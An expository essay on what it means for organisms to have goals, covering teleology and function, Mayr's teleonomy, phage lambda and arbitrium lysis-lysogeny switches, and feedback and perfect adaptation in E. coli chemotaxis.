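# Goals in simple organisms and in rational agents: natural selection, feedback, representation and planning

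## What it means to say that something has a goal

In the widest sense of the word, a goal is an outcome that a process or action tends to bring about, and that people cite to explain why that process or action occurs. Such explanations usually take the form "it does X to get Y", and scientists apply them to very different things. A virus enters a cell to copy itself. A bacterium swims to reach water with more oxygen. A young sunflower bends to catch more light. An ape carries a stick to a termite mound to fish for insects, and a chess program gives up a knight to win the game.

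All five sentences can be true, but different facts make them true. The sentence about the virus is true because, in the past, only particles that got into cells left descendants. The particle itself drifts and does not steer towards a cell. The bacterium has a similar history, but it also has a mechanism that senses chemicals as it moves and changes its swimming in response. The sunflower responds by growing faster on one side of its stem than on the other. The natural reading of the sentence about the ape is that the animal has the insects in mind before it sets out, but that is a hypothesis about its psychology and needs experiments to support it. A conventional chess program has no evolutionary history. Its programmers wrote down what counts as a win, and the program examines positions that its moves could lead to.

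### The vocabulary

*Teleology* means explaining something by the end it serves or aims at. *Teleonomy* is the narrower term for the end-directedness of evolved organisms, with no claim that anyone foresees or intends the end. On the historical definition, the *function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a function. This definition also separates functions from lucky uses. Noses hold up spectacles, for example, but that is not their function because they did not evolve to do it. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) reviews several rival definitions, including one on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of history.

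In *feedback*, a system senses the result of its action and uses that result to correct its next action, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The *controlled variable* is the quantity a feedback system actually holds steady or drives towards a value. For a thermostat mounted next to a radiator, that quantity is the temperature of the air beside the radiator, which may have little to do with whether the people in the room are comfortable.

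A *represented goal* is an inner state that stands for an outcome and helps to cause the behaviour that brings it about. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present value. Someone who drives to the old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit, and psychologists use a similar mismatch between a response and the present value of its outcome to test for represented goals in animals. A *world model* is inner information that lets a system predict what would follow from actions it has not taken. *Planning* means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of actions and evaluating their predicted results. Plans often include *subgoals*, also called instrumental goals, which are intermediate states that a system pursues because they help it reach a further goal. For example, a traveller who means to be in Rome by Friday must first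 get to the airport.

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A system can have a policy without representing a goal, since a table that lists one response for every situation is a policy. The other two terms describe a system from outside. Its *design objective* is what selection, training or construction shaped it to do well at, whether or not it represents that aim. An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to the system because doing so predicts its behaviour.

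### How a later state can explain an earlier one

A swallow leaves northern Europe in autumn in order to escape the cold. It won't reach warmth until weeks later, so in this explanation a future state seems to cause a present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, gives this as one of four reasons for suspicion of teleological explanations, which explain things by their goals. Such explanations also seemed to require a special life force, to attribute minds to things that have none, and to conflict with explanation by mechanisms, because of both the life force and the backward causation.

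The worry about backward causation is the easiest to answer. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. A cut that never happens cannot influence the knife from the future. Similarly, Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. Whatever drives the salmon must therefore already exist when it sets out.

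In human action the present cause is an intention. A commuter walks to the station because she already intends to catch a train, and she would have walked there even if the train had turned out to be cancelled. The swallow needs no intention, because it inherited a mechanism that sends it south in autumn. Earlier swallows that had this mechanism survived and bred more often than those that stayed, so the warmth they reached explains why today's birds have it. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright gave this pattern a general form: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This definition is not circular for an evolved trait, because the past effects of earlier copies explain why the present copies exist.

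Someone can reject the charge that goal-directedness involves backward causation without explaining goals away. Tugby regards the charge as a misunderstanding and holds that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible feature of the world.

For a time, many biologists avoided wording that implied purpose. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this scruple rested on a confusion, because describing a mechanism as end-directed does not imply that the end itself produces the behaviour. In a 1958 chapter on adaptation and behaviour, he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe what they saw without accepting what he called Aristotelian teleology, the doctrine that ends are productive causes. Aristotle probably did not hold that doctrine. Mayr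 (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, reports that modern specialists read him as writing about the development and adaptation of living things in "remarkably modern" terms.

The new word also owed something to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which had explained purposive behaviour by feedback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feedback explains how an organism reaches its goal, and natural selection explains why the organism has feedback mechanisms.

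### Mayr's categories

Pittendrigh did not define the term rigorously, and other biologists soon extended its meaning. Mayr tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing several kinds of phenomena that people had grouped together as teleological.

Mayr first set aside automatic physical processes, which he called teleomatic. A river flows to the sea, a heated piece of iron cools, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground. These processes have endpoints but no goals, and it makes no sense to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone released from the hand falls so predictably that it could also be called programmed to fall. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a stone that falls in the mountains and kills someone was programmed to kill. But Engels could answer that the stone was programmed only to fall. A better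 basis for the distinction is that stones have not undergone natural selection, which Mayr says elsewhere in the same article constantly adjusts an organism's program according to the value of the end it reaches.

Mayr defines a teleonomic process as "one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". His examples include migration, courtship, food-getting and the growth of an embryo. He uses "program" to mean coded information, above all in DNA, that exists before the process starts. Later critics have found this idea closer to metaphor than to genetics. Pittendrigh used "teleonomy" more broadly, and his sense is the safer one to keep because it does not depend on whether genomes really are programs.

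Mayr's 1992 scheme left out purposive behaviour, in which an animal acts on an aim it has in mind, because he thought that words such as "purpose" and "intention" brought unnecessary psychological problems into biology. By the time he wrote *What Makes Biology Unique?* (Mayr 2004), he had decided that leaving it out was a mistake. Jays bury acorns and pine seeds in autumn and find them again at the end of winter, and a pride of lionesses may split into two groups so that one can cut off the prey's escape from behind. Mayr saw no difference in principle between humans and "thinking animals" in such planning.

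He may be right about jays and lionesses, but descriptions of clever behaviour in the wild are weak evidence of what goes on inside the animal. Okasha gives the example of *Portia*, a hunting spider that seems to scan the ground before it sets out, then takes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. This looks like planning, but Okasha, following Louise Barrett's book *Beyond the Brain*, reads the experiments as suggesting that the spider uses a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines.

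Adapted features, such as a stag's antlers or the valves in a vein, exist because of natural selection, but they are structures, not activities. As Okasha puts it, one can sensibly ask what antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Mayr called such features the executive organs of teleonomic activities. The heart, for example, carries out the circulation of the blood. He also denied that natural selection has any goal of its own, since it "starts anew in every generation" and often leads into dead ends.

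### Function and goal can come apart

Antlers have a function but no goal. When a behaviour has both, they are often the same. It makes little difference, for example, whether we call attracting mates the function of a bird's dance or its goal. But Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day. He wrote that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial lights can show. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

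Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. The plankton respond mainly to light, but the behaviour was probably favoured for another benefit that correlates with light. The leading hypothesis is that it helps them avoid predators, and oxygen is unlikely to be the reason. Wright's point still holds, because the plankton respond to one thing and benefit from another. But the correction slightly weakens his description of plankton as keeping light constant. That description implies that light intensity is their controlled variable, whereas a cue may trigger movement without the animal holding anything steady.

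Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha disagrees. Suppose a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal leads to a further benefit. If the benefit raises fitness, so does reaching the goal, and either could count as the function. Which one a biologist calls "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The plankton are a stronger case of a goal that differs from its function, because light and safety from predators are only correlated, and an experimenter with a lamp can change the light without changing how safe the plankton are.

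### Three contexts in which scientists speak of goals

Much of the disagreement over which organisms have goals comes from mixing up debates that use the word differently. Okasha distinguishes three of them.

The oldest is the mid-twentieth-century debate, in which Pittendrigh and Mayr took part, about processes that reliably reach some end despite disturbances. Examples included the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the control of body temperature and the journeys of salmon. Okasha doubts that these form a single natural kind. Explaining how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream, and perhaps the examples have in common only that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim.

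A later debate, among researchers who study animal cognition, is about whether an animal's action comes from a mental representation of the outcome. The standard contrast is between a rat finding its way out of a maze, which seems to require memory and inference, and an insect flying towards a light, which looks like fixed instinct. The insect's flight does not count as goal-directed in this debate, but it does in the older one, because it is an evolved activity with an endpoint. A biologist who calls the flight goal-directed and a psychologist who says it is not may agree on every fact about the insect, because they mean different things by the term. The psychologists' sense is probably now more common in research, judging by Okasha's search of articles published between 1900 and 2021. Of the 14,105 articles with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords,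 only 198 were in biology journals, while neuroscience and psychology had the largest share.

In a third way of talking about goals, evolutionary biologists treat an organism as if it were a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. For example, they may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Biologists can say this without believing that a bee has such a wish. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to have one. In his view, the "goal" refers to the evolutionary function of egg-eating, not to what triggers it in the bee.

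Okasha thinks that talk of goals adds something to talk of functions, because a function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Treating an organism as an agent assumes that its traits evolved to serve one overall end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. This assumption usually holds well enough, but it can fail. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys the sperm bearing a Y. This benefits the chromosome but harms the fly, which makes far fewer viable sperm.

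An animal's behavior can serve the goals of more than one organism. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow it. The ant's foraging still serves its own survival, but its climbing serves the fluke, which has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who explained both behaviors as the pursuits of a single agent would misunderstand the ant.

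## Viruses: ends that come from natural selection

A virus has no nervous system and, outside a cell, no metabolism. If it has ends at all, they come from its ancestry, so viruses are a good example of what natural selection can supply by itself. Bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are among the best studied.

Some phages attach to bacteria with a protein on their tail. When an infected cell copies such a phage's genome, it makes occasional errors, and a few of these change the shape of the tail protein. Most changes make the phage worse at attaching, but occasionally one makes it better, and the offspring inherit the altered gene. Suppose such a variant starts as one phage in a million and leaves 10% more descendants than its rivals in each round of infection. The ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, so it makes up half the population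 after about 145 rounds (1.1 to the power 145 is roughly a million). At forty minutes a round, that takes about four days.

After many such replacements, the tail looks designed to grip that bacterium. The process requires only variation, inheritance and a difference in how often the variants get copied. The tail's function is therefore to get the virus into cells.

### The particle outside the cell

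The virus particle itself does very little. *Rage against the mean* (2026) describes how a phage drifts by diffusion until it bumps into a cell. If its binding protein doesn't hold, the phage drifts away and may meet another cell. Sometimes it attaches permanently to a cell it cannot infect, and so it never reproduces.

A virus particle responds to its surroundings in small ways, but it cannot swim towards a better cell or correct a bad attachment. *Phage Therapy* (2014) points out that the particle takes an active part in docking and in moving its genome across the cell membrane. According to *Morphogenesis of the T4 tail and tail fibers* (2010), the long tail fibres of phage T4 lie folded against its body when conditions are bad for multiplication. In four of the five phages tested in *Viral commitment to infection depends on host metabolism* (2026), commitment to infecting a cell depended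 on the cell's energy supply.

### How phage lambda kills its host or lies dormant

Once phage lambda's genome is inside the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the phage can multiply immediately and burst the cell, which is called lysis. Alternatively, its DNA can join the bacterium's chromosome and lie dormant there, which is called lysogeny. The bacterium then copies the phage's DNA whenever it divides, and the phage can switch to lysis later, typically when something damages the cell's DNA.

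According to *Decision Making by Temperate Phages* (Golding, Coleman and colleagues, 2019), the cell's machinery starts reading the phage DNA at two places and at first makes only two phage proteins, N and Cro. N lets the machinery read past certain stop signals, which yields proteins for both outcomes. O and P copy the phage genome, and Q switches on the genes that build new particles and burst the cell. CII favours dormancy. It turns on the genes for CI and for the enzyme that inserts phage DNA into the chromosome, and it blocks the production of Q. If enough CI accumulates, it shuts down both places where reading began and keeps its own gene active, so the phage stays dormant. Cro keeps CI from building up by repressing the early genes, including the one for CII. A bacterial enzyme, FtsH, breaks CII down, and another phage protein, CIII, protects CII by giving FtsH something else to break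 down.

The outcome depends on how many phages infect the same cell. Experiments on whole cultures fitted a simple rule that one phage leads to lysis and two or more lead to dormancy. In *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010) made phages fluorescent, counted them on individual bacteria and filmed what followed. About a third of the cells with a single phage went dormant, however, and the proportion rose gradually with the number of phages. It was also higher in shorter cells, where the same number of phage genomes is more concentrated.

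Their data fitted a formula in which each phage turns towards lysis or dormancy separately, and the cell goes dormant only if all of them turn that way:

P(m, l) = [p(m/l)]^m

Here m is the number of phages, l is the cell's length relative to the median, and p is the chance that any one phage turns towards dormancy. With two phages in a cell of median length, the fitted curve gives each a chance of about 75%. The cell goes dormant only if both phages turn towards it, which happens in about 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of cases. Zeng and colleagues call this a unanimous vote. As evidence, they found that cells that burst after infection by several phages had often begun to activate the dormancy pathway, while cells that burst after infection by one phage had not. It is a puzzle how phages in one cell could act separately, since their proteins should mix within seconds.

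The effect of phage number is also puzzling, because doubling the genomes doubles the rate at which the cell makes every early phage protein, so whichever protein is ahead with one phage should still be ahead with two. Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026), in *Counting to two*, show mathematically how an enzyme like FtsH could make the number matter. Without the enzyme, both the lysis protein and the dormancy protein would accumulate in proportion to the square of time. The enzyme breaks down the dormancy protein, which eventually slows its rise to a linear one. With one genome, the lysis protein then overtakes it and reaches its threshold first. With two, both proteins accumulate faster, and the dormancy protein can reach its own threshold before the breakdown has had much effect. In this model, the number of genomes needed for dormancy is proportional to the square of the breakdown rate.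 Slowing the enzyme by 30% therefore roughly halves the number (0.7² = 0.49), which could make a single phage enough.

That model assumes that lambda commits within about five minutes, while the number of genomes is still constant. Coleman, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Bacteriophage self-counting in the presence of viral replication*, give genome copying a much larger role. When they infected cells with a mutant that cannot copy itself, gene activity increased with the number of phages but did not split into two patterns. In their model of the normal phage, CII drives a pulse of CI production during roughly the first 30 minutes. Two phages make about twice as much CI as one, enough to suppress both Cro and further copying. A single phage makes too little, so copying continues, the genes for Cro multiply, and the cell proceeds to lysis. The mutant needs three or four phages for dormancy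 where the normal phage needs two, which suggests that copying plays some part.

Dormancy is usually thought to benefit phages that share a cell because phages then probably outnumber the bacteria nearby, so a burst of new particles would find few hosts. In *Coinfecting phages impede each other's entry into the cell*, Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the number of phage genomes inside a cell reflects the ratio of phages to bacteria outside. The number of phages attached to each cell reflected that ratio, but the number that got in did not. An attached phage's chance of entry fell from about 60% when it was alone to about 30% when ten had attached, apparently because attachment disturbs the cell's membrane. Ten attached phages therefore deliver about three genomes, instead of the six expected if each entered as often as a lone phage.

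It is therefore misleading to say that lambda infers the ratio of phages to bacteria. The evolutionary explanation can still hold, since a crude response will spread if it leaves more descendants on average than the alternatives. But that explanation doesn't cover every phage. Golding and colleagues note that phage P1 reportedly goes dormant equally often no matter how many phages infect the cell, and that in phage Mu dormancy seems to become rarer as the number rises, though this may be because Mu is toxic to its host.

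### Arbitrium: a signal from earlier infections

Lambda's switch depends on what is inside one cell. Some phages that infect *Bacillus* bacteria also respond to earlier infections in other cells. Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues found this by accident while testing whether infected bacteria release a substance that alerts other bacteria (*Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, 2017). They infected cultures with four different phages, filtered out the bacteria and phages after three hours, and grew fresh bacteria in the remaining liquid. In the liquid from cultures infected with one of the phages, phi3T, far fewer of the fresh bacteria burst when phi3T infected them.

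Treating the liquid with a protein-digesting enzyme removed the effect, and bacteria that could not import short peptides did not show it. The phage's genome contained a gene for a suitable peptide, six amino acids long. The team named the signalling system arbitrium, after the Latin for "decision". Adding a synthetic version of the peptide raised the share of bacteria carrying dormant phage from 18% to 48% an hour after infection. The peptide's effect on culture growth levelled off at 500 nanomolar.

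Early in an infection, the phage's genes produce the peptide, which leaves the cell, and a receptor called AimR, which stays inside. AimR molecules join in pairs that bind the phage DNA and turn on a gene called *aimX*, which favours lysis. When the peptide has built up outside, bacteria take it in, and it binds to AimR and separates the pairs. AimR then lets go of the DNA, the activity of *aimX* falls more than twentyfold, and dormancy becomes more likely. Half of the peptide's maximum effect comes at 138 nanomolar. In a culture that started with one phage per thousand bacteria, the peptide became detectable after two hours, or three cycles of infection. It reached effective levels after two and a half to three hours, by which time there were about as many phages as bacteria.

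Erez and colleagues found 112 relatives of the receptor gene, nearly all of them in *Bacillus* phages, along with several different versions of the peptide. When they tested phi3T and a related phage, spBeta, each responded only to its own version. *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction* (2021) reports that arbitrium also influences when dormant phages leave the chromosome.

### What "decide" means for a phage

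Biologists say that these phages "decide", "count" and "communicate". These words are harmless if "decide" means that a molecular switch has two stable outcomes and that conditions affect which one follows. The outcome also depends partly on chance. Even when there is so much peptide that adding more has no effect, phi3T goes dormant in only about half the bacteria.

The peptide's concentration carries information about recent infections, so the peptide arguably represents something about the circumstances of the choice. A represented goal would have to stand for the outcome of the choice, such as a large number of surviving offspring. Okasha describes one way such a representation could work, in which a system compares an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, and then changes the actual state accordingly. Researchers have found nothing in lambda or phi3T that makes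 this comparison. Erez and colleagues did not find out how *aimX* acts, but a represented outcome has no obvious role in the steps they did trace.

Arbitrium resembles feedback because the peptide from earlier infections changes later ones. But it cannot correct those earlier infections, since lysis is irreversible for an individual phage.

### Treating an organism as an agent that pursues fitness

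Biologists can often predict when a phage will switch between dormancy and lysis without knowing how the switch works, by asking what the phage would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Suppose that lysis releases 100 particles and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of infecting another cell. On average, the burst leads to 0.5 new infections. A dormant phage has two copies after its host divides once, so dormancy is better. If each particle's chance were 1 in 5, the burst would lead to an average of 20 new infections, and lysis would probably be better. The calculation therefore predicts dormancy when hosts are scarce and lysis when they are plentiful.

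Lambda and phi3T broadly fit the prediction, although their switches are different. So does VP882, a phage of the cholera bacterium. Golding and colleagues report that it responds to a chemical that the bacteria themselves release, and that it switches to lysis when they are dense. P1 and Mu do not fit the prediction, which suggests that the method can fail or that the biologist may have overlooked a disadvantage. The method should work best for traits that selection has had a long time to shape, in conditions like those the organism still meets.

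It also depends on Okasha's condition that the organism's traits share one purpose. He compares organisms with people, whose aims must be reasonably consistent and whose actions must tend to further them. If someone's aims conflict badly enough, we can't say what they are trying to do. In an organism, finding food, keeping warm and mating usually all serve fitness, because most genes in a body can reach the next generation only if that body reproduces. Organisms have also evolved mechanisms that suppress conflict, such as the fair division of chromosomes, which gives each of a gene's two versions an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg.

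The sperm-killing X chromosome in *Drosophila* escapes this control. An ordinary X is in about half of a male's working sperm, but this one is in all of them, so it can spread even though the male makes fewer working sperm. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. Such a gene could spread, though selection would favour genes elsewhere in the genome that suppressed it. An evolutionary biologist could explain the killing, but not by saying that the mouse does it to leave surviving offspring.

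A phage's genome and its host's can share a purpose at one time and not at another. While phage lambda is dormant, it is copied only when the bacterium divides, so both benefit from the cell's survival. After damage to the cell's DNA, the phage can multiply and escape while the bacterium dies, so their interests diverge. Phages that share a cell can also conflict with one another. *Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host* (Trinh, Székely and colleagues, 2017) reports that lambda phages cooperate when establishing dormancy but compete during lysis. A biologist who treats the infected cell as one agent needs to know whether the genomes inside it are cooperating or competing.

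### Carrying out an adaptation without computing fitness

An organism whose traits all serve one purpose need not work out what would serve that purpose. The biologist does the calculation about bursts and divisions, while lambda has only the concentrations of a few proteins and a switch inherited from phages that left more descendants than their rivals. The egg-eating honeybee doesn't calculate either, and Okasha attributes her behaviour to hormonal impulses.

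A virus can keep making an inherited response when the response no longer helps it reproduce. In some of their experiments, Erez and colleagues added synthetic peptide to cultures that had ten bacteria for every phage. Fewer bacteria burst than in cultures without the peptide, even though there were plenty of hosts. An agent that calculated its fitness might make the same mistake at first, since the peptide is normally good evidence that hosts are running out, but it could revise its estimate when the evidence proved unreliable. Phi3T has no known way to do that. If someone kept adding peptide to cultures full of bacteria, the response would change only over generations, as mutants that did not respond to the peptide left more offspring.

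## Bacteria: steering by feedback

*E. coli*, phage lambda's host, can sense the effect of its own movement and change that movement within seconds, which no phage can do. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals *chemotaxis*, and a chemical that draws bacteria an *attractant*. *E. coli* reliably finds its way towards certain sugars and amino acids, although it cannot turn to face them.

### Runs and tumbles

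The cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims with about six thin, helical filaments called flagella. Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a small motor at the base of each filament can spin it in either direction. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments work together as a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path at about 20 micrometres a second. This movement, called a run, lasts about 1 second on average. When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles, jerking about almost on the spot for about 0.1 seconds. It then runs again in a new direction, more or less at random.

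A swimming bacterium can't hold a course for long, because collisions with water molecules turn it by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds. Comparing the concentration of a chemical at its front and back wouldn't help it steer. A swimming cell always absorbs slightly more molecules in front, whichever way it is going, so every direction would seem to lead to a higher concentration.

*E. coli* compares concentrations over time instead. In 1974 Brown and Berg put swimming cells in a uniform solution and used an enzyme to produce an attractant, glutamate, everywhere at once. No direction was better than any other, but all the runs became longer. The cells were responding to the rise in concentration over time, which in nature usually means that a cell is swimming towards the source.

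To measure how far back in time cells compare concentrations, researchers fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released a brief pulse of attractant beside them. For about 1 second, the motor turned counterclockwise more of the time than usual. It then did so less than usual for about 3 seconds before returning to normal. Berg infers that attractant sensed during the last second makes running more likely, while attractant sensed during the 3 seconds before that makes it less likely. The two effects are equal in size, so a constant concentration has no net effect. If the concentration rises by 1% of its starting value every second, its average over the last second is about 2% higher than its average over the previous three, because the midpoints of the two periods are 2 seconds apart. This difference prolongs the current run.

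Runs down the gradient are no shorter than usual, because the cells do not respond to gradual decreases. Berg therefore calls *E. coli* an "optimist". Lengthening the runs up the gradient is enough to move the cells toward better conditions, although many summaries describe them as tumbling sooner when conditions get worse.

To see why, imagine a cell in a tube so narrow that it can swim only up or down the gradient. Its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down, and each new run is equally likely to go either way. An average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. Ignoring the time spent tumbling, its net drift is

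20 × (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1) = 4 micrometres a second.

Real cells do worse, partly because many of their runs go mostly sideways. Berg simulated 100 cells in three dimensions for 10 minutes each, and they drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of their swimming speed. In the one track Berg illustrates, most of the progress came from two long runs. A bacterium can only delay its next random turn, whereas the bloodhound to which Berg compares it can turn towards the scent it is following.

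### From the receptor to the motor

The signal starts at receptors in the cell's membrane, which bind attractant molecules outside the cell. Inside, each receptor is attached to an enzyme, CheA. When CheA is active, it adds a phosphate group to itself and passes the phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to a motor, binds to it and makes it more likely to turn clockwise, which produces a tumble. Attractant makes CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors switch to clockwise less often, and the run continues.

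The signal also has to fade quickly, or the cell would respond to conditions it had already left behind. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY, and in a mutant with defective CheZ the response is about ten times slower. The pathway is very sensitive. Berg estimates that if attractant binds to one more of a cell's roughly 600 aspartate receptors, the fraction of time its motors spend turning counterclockwise rises briefly by about 0.1.

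### Perfect adaptation

*E. coli* can sense gradients across background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000, according to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the biocircuits course. It can do so because CheA's activity returns to the same level after any lasting change in the background, which biologists call perfect, or exact, adaptation. If CheA's activity depended only on the amount of attractant, a cell with such a sensitive pathway would hardly ever tumble in rich surroundings, and a further rise in concentration could make no difference to it.

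Two more enzymes make it possible. CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and these make CheA more active. CheB takes the tags off. Let m be the average number of tags on a receptor and A the fraction of receptors that are active. In a simplified model,

dm/dt = kR − kB·A

The first term is the rate at which CheR adds tags. It is constant because CheR is scarce, with only about one molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, and so works at full speed all the time. The second is the rate at which CheB removes them, and it is proportional to A because CheB acts only on active receptors. When m stops changing, the two rates are equal, so

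A = kR/kB

The background concentration does not appear in this result. Suppose kR is 0.1 per second and kB is 0.3 per second, so a third of the receptors are active at rest. The cell then enters richer water, and the active fraction drops to 0.1. CheR still adds tags at 0.1 per second, but CheB now removes them at only 0.03 per second. The number of tags grows, and the activity rises with it until a third of the receptors are active again. In even richer water the cell would need more tags, but its activity would return to the same third. The equation stops applying if the receptors run out of places for tags.

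Engineers call this *integral feedback*. Writing A* for the resting activity kR/kB, the equation becomes dm/dt = kB·(A* − A), and adding up the changes since time zero gives

m(t) = m(0) + kB ∫ (A* − A) dt

The number of tags is thus a running total of past errors, where an error is the gap between the resting activity and the actual activity. A heater whose output is proportional to the present error would leave a room slightly too cold in winter, because it would produce no heat once the error reached zero. If its output depends on the accumulated error instead, it can keep producing heat when the present error is zero, and its output settles only when the room is at the right temperature. Methyl tags work the same way in the cell, since they keep offsetting the attractant after the activity has returned to normal.

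Earlier models of chemotaxis achieved perfect adaptation only if the amounts and speeds of the enzymes matched precisely. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that the match was unnecessary if CheB acts only on active receptors. If CheB also acted on inactive ones, the balance would depend on how many of those there were, and hence on the background. In the simplest version of their model, CheB's rate levels off at high activity, and the resting activity is

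A = Kb·VR/(VB − VR)

where VR and VB are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and Kb is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. The background is absent from this formula too. Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model and randomly doubled or halved all its biochemical parameters at once. More than 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, though the time they took to adapt varied a lot.

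Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They engineered *E. coli* to control the amount of CheR, added a large dose of attractant and measured how often the cells tumbled before and after. The biocircuits chapter gives figures read from their graphs. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level, the time to adapt fell from about 22 minutes to 1 minute, and the resting rate of tumbling rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 per second. But the precision of adaptation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2, where 1 is perfect. The simple equation predicts this pattern. More CheR means a larger kR, which raises the resting activity and restores it faster, but the activity still returns to its starting level. Cells with no CheR did not tumble at all.

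These adaptation times are long because the dose was large enough to overwhelm the receptors. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured adaptation time of about 7 seconds for small changes.

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues proved that integral feedback is built into Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any system needs some form of it to adapt perfectly without precise tuning. If they are right, Alon and colleagues' experiment is evidence for integral feedback in the cell even if the details of the model are wrong.

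Adaptation also lets the cell measure a rate of change. While the cell climbs a gradient, the attractant concentration keeps rising, and the number of tags must keep increasing to offset it. If the tags increase at a steady rate r, the equation gives A = (kR − r)/kB. With the numbers above and r = 0.03 per second, the activity is 0.23 instead of 0.33, so the cell tumbles less for as long as the climb lasts. A steeper climb lowers the activity further. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the circuit as a differentiator combined with a low-pass filter, so it responds to the rate of change and smooths out rapid fluctuations. On this view, perfect adaptation results from sensing changes over time.

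### What is the controlled variable?

Chemotaxis involves two feedback loops. In the inner loop, receptor activity and the methyl tags affect each other, even in a cell stuck to glass. In the outer loop, swimming through the water changes the concentration at the receptors, which changes how long the cell keeps swimming. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, call the outer loop "behavioral feedback" and point out that it can keep the sensors away from their resting state.

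Only the inner loop returns a quantity to a fixed value, so the controlled variable in the strict sense is receptor activity. But receptor activity is a poor candidate for the bacterium's goal, because it settles at kR/kB in any uniform solution, with or without sugar, and is below that value when the bacterium is climbing towards food.

The concentration of attractant is a more natural candidate, since the outer loop tends to increase it. But there is no particular concentration at which the cell stops climbing because it has enough. Even "more attractant" is not quite what the cell responds to. Mattingly and colleagues identify the relevant signal as the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration:

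s = d(log c)/dt

A rise from 10 to 11 micromolar therefore counts the same as a rise from 1 to 1.1 over the same time. When Brown and Berg made glutamate everywhere at once, s was positive whatever the cells did, so the cells ran for longer without benefit. The cells' rule, "run for longer while s is positive", takes them to higher concentrations only when their own swimming causes the rise.

An observer could ignore the mechanism and call the source of the attractant the goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, offer two ways to measure how well an organism pursues such a goal. *Persistence* is how much more likely than chance the organism is to move towards the goal after something knocks it off course. *Plasticity* is higher the less the organism's path lengthens when it starts farther away, relative to the path of something that heads straight there. Both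 are matters of degree, and a bacterium can be scored on the same scales as a person following a heat gradient.

Lee and McShea do not offer these scores as a test of whether something has a goal, and whether feedback is enough for having one is a separate dispute. The scores also can't determine what the goal is. If a lump of sugar sits at the top of a gradient, a bacterium that reaches it scores equally well whether we call the goal "the sugar", "food" or "the place where most receptors are occupied". To tell these descriptions apart, an experimenter needs attractants that are not food, or foods that are not attractants.

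### Swimming towards food they cannot use

The biochemist Julius Adler found both in the 1960s. At the time, many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a chemical. If so, a bacterium would have to break the chemical down before it could be attracted. Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), which Lecuit reproduces in the course notes *Cellular Motility*. Adler pushed a thin glass tube of the chemical into a drop of liquid containing *E. coli*, took it out after an hour, and counted the bacteria that had swum inside.

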